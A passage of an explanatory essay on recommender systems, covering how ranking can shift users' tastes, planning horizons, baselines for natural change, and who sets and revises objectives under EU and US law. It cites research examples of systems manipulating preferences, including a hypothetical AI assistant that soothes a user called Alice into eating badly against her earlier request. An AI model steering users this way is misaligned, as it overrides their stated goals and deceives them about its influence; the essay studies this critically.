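In the X experiment described earlier, switching the ranked feed on changed people's views but switching it off did not. Gauthier and colleagues also found that people moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one followed new accounts, which raised the share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds by 60%. An operator that treated those follows as independent evidence of what people want would be partly measuring its own influence.

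It is also hard to tell whether a recommender has created a taste or discovered one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which a short-video platform encouraged users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the week of the campaign, and use remained higher for several weeks after the clips stopped.

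Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the system went on recommending related videos. They argue that the differences between users with more and less previous exposure fit this explanation better than persuasion or novelty. But the record could look similar if the campaign had created the taste. People with an existing taste should respond strongly to the first few clips, whereas a new taste would presumably grow with repetition. Even if the system did discover an existing taste, the discovery left users who wanted more sleep worse off.

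### How far ahead do systems plan?

By 2022, companies including YouTube and Meta were leading work on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise its total reward over time. Carroll and colleagues wrote then that the method had improved performance on real services, but that nobody had measured how often recommenders changed preferences in manipulative ways. The experiments with real users don't measure this either, because none tested whether a system picked items for their effect on later tastes.

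The formulas that Instagram and X have published use a shorter time horizon, mostly scoring a post by what the user is likely to do with it. The podcast research in the previous section counts return visits over 59 days, but predicting the delayed result of one recommendation is simpler than planning a series of them. Companies publish too little to show how far ahead their current systems plan.

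Keeping the planning horizon short is an obvious safeguard. It removes kinds of influence that take many steps, and it leaves less time for the gains from a change of taste to outweigh any losses from causing it. Carroll and colleagues study a simple case with two possible tastes and a change that can't be undone. They prove that if the best average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that maximises current satisfaction will always bring about the change once it plans far enough ahead.

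But a short horizon can make other harms worse. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will favor it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A system can also change people even if it doesn't plan ahead. In the 2022 simulation, the recommender that looked one step ahead moved users in the same direction as the long-range one, but less far.

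Engineers can also lengthen a recommender's horizon by accident. Krueger and colleagues simulated several recommenders that each predicted only immediate clicks, and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This selection favoured recommenders whose earlier choices had made users easier to predict. Users' interests drifted sooner, faster and further than without the replacement. They also tried moving the recommenders between separate groups of users, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in very simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

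Companies run a similar outer loop when they test several rankings on live traffic and keep the one with the best results. If they judge the rankings by how much people use the app a month later, they may select one that changes users' tastes, even though each ranking only predicts the next click. The comparison is loose because selection in the simulation had more control over the recommenders than ordinary weight tuning does.

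### Is "natural" change a safe baseline?

A second safeguard is to compare how people change with how they would have changed without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues (2024) examine two versions. One scores recommendations by the tastes people would have had without the system, and the other forbids the system to alter how tastes develop. The second is so strict that in most of their examples the system isn't allowed to do anything. Both versions also rule out helpful influence. For example, if a teenager would have drifted towards extreme dieting without any recommender, that drift counts as natural, so a system that led her away from it would be interfering.

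Nobody can observe the natural course directly either. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations in 2022 because these remove the ranking's influence, but getting a random feed is not the same as having no recommender. In the Indian experiment, a random feed reduced time on the platform by 35%, and the users it affected most reported spending more time on other apps, many of which presumably rank their content too.

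Another option is to let people take a break from recommendations and see where their tastes settle. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their original preferences. The model is based on the assumption that opinions return to a baseline once the influence stops. The lasting follows on X suggest that they don't always return. Users also have to notice that they are changing before they can resist.

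### Education, art and a person's own approval

Changing people's preferences can't be harmful in itself, because good teachers and artists do it too. A student may begin a history course out of duty and end it reading about the Ottoman Empire for pleasure. Krueger and colleagues say they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. They usually prefer a system with no incentive to change people over one with an incentive to keep them the same. The penalty for departing from a user's initial taste creates an incentive to keep users the same, which is one reason Carroll and colleagues describe that measure as crude and don't rely on it alone.

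People also need to try things to find out what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns her preferences from what a provider offers her, and finds that she learns more when the offers vary independently. For example, if a service only ever shows her comedies with the same actor, she can't tell whether she likes comedies or the actor. A recommender that offers people a wide range of things is therefore more plausibly educating them than one that repeats whatever worked last time.

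One way to decide which changes are acceptable is to trust the judgement a person would reach after reflection, with good information. Carroll and colleagues see this as evaluating every change by the values of one version of the person, and object that somebody has to choose which version. In practice, an operator can only ask the person as they are now, and the system may already have influenced them. In another of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her does. She ends up eating badly but is sincerely content, so she would approve of what the assistant did.

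Asking people before and after would catch Alice's case, because her earlier self would have been horrified. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could let people score the change itself as well as its results. For example, a music service might ask listeners whether they want it to broaden their taste, then ask some months later whether they are glad it did. Someone who has never enjoyed opera can't know what loving it would be like, so their first answer will always be partly a guess. But they can say whether they want the service to try, and for how long. The service also shouldn't treat permission to broaden someone's taste in music as permission to change their politics.

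## Who may set and revise the objective?

On a commercial platform, the company decides what its recommender maximises. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has the final say because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes. Users have some influence, but mainly as test subjects. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that users can usually react only through the kinds of feedback the designers provided.

### What the business model allows

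Advertisers pay for attention, so companies can most easily approve a revision that loses some clicks now but keeps people coming back. YouTube did this when it switched to watch time, as did Facebook when it switched to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Companies can also approve changes that cost almost nothing or help them avoid lawsuits. A revision that reduces use and brings the company no later benefit is much harder to approve. Zuckerberg ruled out such revisions in advance when he refused to accept a "material tradeoff" with MSI.

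Competition also makes the objective harder to revise, because managers who want to make a costly change may fear losing users to a rival. In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle a case in which US states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children, which Meta denies. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), some terms tighten if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar ones. The default limit for users under 18 would fall from two hours a day to one, and Meta would pay more. NPR says the rising payments appear meant to reduce the competitive harm to Meta if the others don't join. Meta also has an interest in its rivals being bound by the same limits.

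Rough arithmetic shows how strong Meta's incentive is to refuse a new ranking. Prothom Alo's *Meta, US states agree $16.7b settlement in landmark teen safety case* puts the settlement at up to $16.7 billion over ten years, or about $1.7 billion a year. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion. If a new ranking cut the use of all Meta's apps by 7%, the fall that Stray and colleagues measured on Facebook, and revenue fell in proportion, Meta would lose about $14 billion a year. The largest ordinary fine under the EU's platform law is 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta, so a company expecting to pay it once would still save money by refusing to change.

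But Meta could limit the ranking change to Europe. If Europe brought in a quarter of its revenue, the same 7% would cost $3.5 billion a year, and the fine would exceed three years of losses. A regulator can therefore make a costly revision worthwhile within its own territory, if the company believes it would otherwise be fined.

### What European law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of its articles deal most directly with recommenders.

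| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | Explain the main parameters of the recommender, and any options for changing them, in the terms and conditions |
| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess systemic risks every year, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and mental well-being |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as adapting the recommender |
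| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling |

None of the four specifies what a company must maximise. Article 27, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the explanation to cover the "most significant" criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A company could comply by stating clearly that it ranks videos mainly by predicted watch time. The law firm Freshfields points out that platforms needn't describe every parameter they use.

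Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, but that feed can still rank posts by engagement. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour, so a feed that shows everyone the most-liked posts complies. When TikTok introduced its non-profiled feed in 2023, it said that users who turned personalisation off would see videos popular in their area and around the world.

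The duties to assess and reduce risks go further, since a regulator can use them to challenge the objective itself. But each company writes its own assessment, so it is the first to decide which risks count and how serious they are. An independent auditor then checks the company's compliance every year, and the European Commission can investigate. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, doubts that these safeguards work unless the Commission enforces them. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask the Grok chatbot to undress real people in photographs, including children. She argues that the duty to manage systemic risks should have helped prevent this.

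During 2026 the Commission came closer to regulating the ranking formula. In February it preliminarily found that features of TikTok such as infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July it made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram, and suggested that Meta make their recommenders focus less on engagement (The Brussels Times, *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*).

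On 6 November, the European Commission turned to what TikTok's feed recommends. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how, when users show interest in a subject, the feed gives them more of it, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. An official admitted that the EU was targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). The Commission found that pressing "not interested" might not be enough to change the feed. Its suggestions included relying more on users' explicit preferences, no longer using viewing time as a signal, and testing the algorithm regularly.

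NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes* reports that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". TikTok can still respond to the evidence before the Commission decides. Even if the finding stands, dropping viewing time may achieve less than it seems to, because TikTok could go on predicting likes, shares and comments. These proxies can also reward videos that people would rather not have seen.

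The Commission has made few final decisions. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that by early December 2026 it had issued 20 preliminary findings but fined only three companies: X (€120 million), Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). It had not fined TikTok or Meta. The Commission replies to critics that its decisions must survive in court and that it aims to improve services, not to hand out penalties. But it opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024, and it has taken far longer to judge the company's feed than the company has taken to adjust it.

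On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed another law, the Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* describes it as the first EU consumer law to deal directly with features designed to maximise engagement. The act would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on the text before it can become law, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

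Some members of the Parliament want much more. In an earlier report, the Parliament called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors (Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*). The Social Democrats now want non-personalised recommendations to be the default for everyone, and a Dutch Green member called the proposed off switch a "historic mistake" (The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*).

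### What American law protects

In the United States, a government that wants to change an objective must first show that the First Amendment allows it. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 restricting how large platforms remove and demote posts, and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged both. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also gave guidance on feeds such as Facebook's. She wrote that a company that selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards makes an editorial choice, much as a newspaper does, and that a state may not override that choice merely because it prefers a different balance of views.

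The majority left open whether its reasoning covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and has no content standards. This distinction is hard to apply to a real formula. X's predictions come from behaviour, but someone at X decided that a reply should count ten times as much as a like. If courts protect deliberate standards more strongly than pure engagement ranking, a company could improve its legal position by adding a few editorial rules. A law that required platforms to rank civil or politically balanced posts higher would probably fail in court, however good the evidence for it.

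New York and California took a different approach in 2024. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976 require a parent's consent before a platform shows a minor an "addictive feed". Both define this, with exceptions, as a feed that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or the user's device. Platforms can still show posts from followed accounts in time order without consent. The laws regulate the data a feed uses, not its objective. A platform would need a parent's consent to use a girl's history to steer her away from dieting videos, but might not need it to show every child the most-shared dieting video.

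In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block California's feed rules as a whole, because whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works. The court did block a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. From January 2027, California's law as passed requires companies to make a reasonable effort to determine which users are minors. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules she proposed in September 2025.

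Companies that claim ranking as their own speech may also be held liable for it. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a "blackout challenge" from her feed. In 2025, another appeals court held that Section 230 did protect Facebook's ranking, so the law differs across the country.

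The settlement with Meta avoids much of this uncertainty because Meta agreed to its terms. Minors would get the option of a non-personalised feed, and only a parent could lift the time limits. An independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and the states, would check compliance for ten years and could speak to the attorneys general directly. When the states announced the deal, it still needed a court's approval. Even if approved, it would leave Meta to choose what the personalised feed maximises for a teenager during the permitted two hours.

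### Facebook's experiment with voting

After a protest over its terms of use in 2009, Facebook promised its users a vote on any proposed change that attracted more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind the company if at least 30% of active users took part. By Facebook's count, turnout never reached 1%.

| Vote | Question | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
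| April 2009 | New terms of use | over 600,000 | about 60 million | 74% in favour; Facebook adopted them |
| June 2012 | New data policy | about 343,000 | about 270 million | 87% against; Facebook adopted it |
| December 2012 | A package that included ending the votes | about 669,000 | about 300 million | 88% against; Facebook ended them |

Facebook's last user vote needed about 450 times as many participants as it got. Because the threshold was a share of all users, it became harder to meet as Facebook grew. Under Facebook's rules, 7,000 comments triggered a vote, and the company argued that this had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. That was a reasonable objection to the trigger, but it didn't justify ending the votes.

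The company had a point about who voted. If 10% of users opposed the final package, but opponents were 66 times as likely to vote as supporters, 88% of the votes would go against it. We can't tell from the totals whether the voters shared the views of the majority who didn't vote. None of the three votes concerned News Feed ranking, so even a binding result would have left Facebook in control of its objective.

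### Panels, boards and parliaments

Choosing participants at random avoids relying on whoever volunteers. Aviv Ovadya's *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021) proposes assemblies for platform policy in which people chosen by lot to reflect the population hear from experts and one another before making recommendations. A true random sample of 500 would usually estimate the public's view to within about 4 percentage points, much closer than can be guaranteed with 669,000 volunteers. However, most people decline such invitations, so organisers have to balance the panel by age, education and other traits, but they can't balance it for interest in the subject.

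Meta has consulted the public on policy through community forums, which it runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants discuss a policy in small groups and answer the same survey before and after. In 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality, and in 2023, about 1,500 people from four countries discussed AI chatbots. The participants could advise Meta but not bind it, and Meta chose the subjects. Neither forum dealt with how a feed should rank posts, where the participants' advice could have cost Meta revenue.

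Meta must follow its Oversight Board's decisions on whether individual posts stay up. The board's recommendations about wider policy are only advisory, though Meta must respond to them publicly. The board can therefore restore one activist's post but cannot make Meta change a ranking weight that keeps thousands of similar posts out of view.

Public broadcasters get their aims from outside. Sweden's parliament sets the broad mission and funding of Sveriges Radio, which can't decide on its own to pursue engagement instead. Editors decide how many points a story should earn for including the voices of people affected, and parliament has almost no say in that formula. A listener who disagrees can complain about a broadcast or vote for a different party, but neither is likely to change the score.

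### Objections to each way of setting the objective

People who can write a rule can write it in their own favour. According to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025), Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued in the consultation on the Act that existing EU law already covered the harms. A report collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre shows that the options under discussion in early 2025 included switching addictive features off by default and letting users opt out of algorithmic recommendations. The Commission later proposed a weaker off switch for adults. The change fits the companies' interests, though their lobbying may not have caused it. Governments can also write rules in their own favour. In December 2015, Poland's ruling party passed a law that let a minister appoint and dismiss the heads of public television and radio. A government with that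 power over a broadcaster could presumably also influence how its app ranks the news.

The best answer is to limit what each party may write into the objective. A legislature can require companies to assess risks, publish reasons and run tests without saying which opinions should rank higher. The Digital Services Act mostly follows this approach, although the Commission's suggestion about viewing time shows that a duty to reduce risk can turn into advice about the ranking formula. Written rules also make capture easier to detect, because an auditor can find a new exception for a minister or an advertiser in them.

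A learned objective may have no explicit line that people can challenge. If a retrained model starts to rank posts in one dialect lower, the company could truthfully list "predicted satisfaction" as a main parameter, and the people affected would learn nothing from it. They can still challenge the results without knowing how the model produced them. An auditor could submit pairs of posts that differ only in dialect and compare their scores. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), researchers' access to data under the Digital Services Act should strengthen the evidence on recommenders and give auditors material to use. The people affected also need a way to tell the auditor what to test.

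Participation can fail because the wrong people take part or because the operator ignores them, and both happened at Facebook. Random selection, payment and convenient hours help with the first problem. An operator can address the second by giving participants a specific decision to make. Ekstrand and colleagues recount that early participatory design defined power as control over decisions and divided it among the parties. Designers, for example, kept the technical choices, while experts in the work made the choices specific to that work. A music service could likewise let a panel of artists and listeners set the minimum share of plays for new artists, and let engineers find a formula that meets it. The company would find a single number harder to ignore than a long report of suggestions.

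Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, objects to the Digital Fairness Act's off switch because user controls leave individuals to protect themselves from a system designed to hold their attention. The Commission found that teenagers can easily dismiss Instagram's time reminders, and that parental controls work only if parents have the skill and time to understand them. At the trial in California, Adam Mosseri admitted that he had promoted safety tools for teenagers without disclosing how few teenagers had used them in early tests. Stray and colleagues warn that users may feel in control without being in control.

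A protective default answers much of this objection. If the feed starts without personalisation, people who never open the settings won't be drawn into a rabbit hole of personalised recommendations, and those who want a personalised feed can ask for it. The company would then have to persuade people to turn personalisation on. But people who like their recommendations would lose them if they never found the switch, and the default wouldn't protect anyone from a feed of popular but hateful posts. Somebody must still choose the default, and that choice affects more people than any optional setting does.

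### What an accountable revision needs

Suppose a video service plans to halve the weight on watch time and double the weight on predicted satisfaction. The company may be the right body to make this change, but users, creators and regulators need a way to find out about it, examine it and object.

People affected by a change to the objective need notice before it takes effect. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must tell users about significant changes to its terms, and Article 27 requires those terms to include the main parameters of its recommender system. A large change in the importance of watch time should therefore trigger notice, but a company can describe its parameters so loosely that the description never needs to change. The notice should give the old and new weights, or at least the size and direction of the change. A 2019 EU regulation set a minimum of 15 days' notice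 for traders before a platform changed its terms. Urgent safety measures could take effect at once and lapse after, say, 60 days unless the company publishes its reasons for keeping them.

The company's reasons for changing the objective should state what it expects to happen and who may lose. A prediction such as "We expect fewer people to regret their evening, and makers of very long videos to lose up to a tenth of their views" could turn out to be false, unlike "To improve your experience". The company should also disclose the expected effect on its revenue, so that readers can better judge the other reasons.

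The company should keep a dated log of changes, along with the alternatives that staff rejected and any objections, so that someone asking two years later can learn why the weight changed and what the company knew. The public learned of Facebook's internal warnings about reshares only through leaked documents. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years. They must also publish the assessments, but may remove confidential information. An auditor with access to the full record could check that the published version leaves out nothing important.

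The company should decide what counts as success before it runs the test. Otherwise it can look through dozens of results and report whichever improved. For the video service, the main measure might be the share of people who regret their month of viewing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 28%, it would need about 8,000 survey answers from each of two groups, one with the old formula and one with the new. If a tenth of people reply, it must ask 80,000 in each group. YouTube could do that in a day, but a small network might be able to detect only larger effects. Somebody outside the team that designed the change should judge the result, and the company should state in the test plan which result would lead it to reverse the change.

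Appeals are the weakest part of the present system. Meta's promises to improve the complaints process on Facebook and Instagram became binding on 30 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will be able to explain why and attach up to three files. But the legal right to complain covers only posts that a platform restricts as illegal or against its rules. A documentary maker who loses half her audience because the recommender now gives less weight to watch time has no decision to appeal, since she hasn't broken a rule.

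A group of creators could have the right to challenge a revision. Giving every creator a right to a particular rank would be unworkable, since each post that rises pushes another down. If 500 makers of long videos showed that they had lost far more than the 10% the company predicted, a panel independent of the ranking team could examine the record and order a new test, a slower rollout or a return to the old weights. The panel would need access to the data, a deadline and the power to bind the company. The 589,000 people who voted against Facebook's final package lacked that power.
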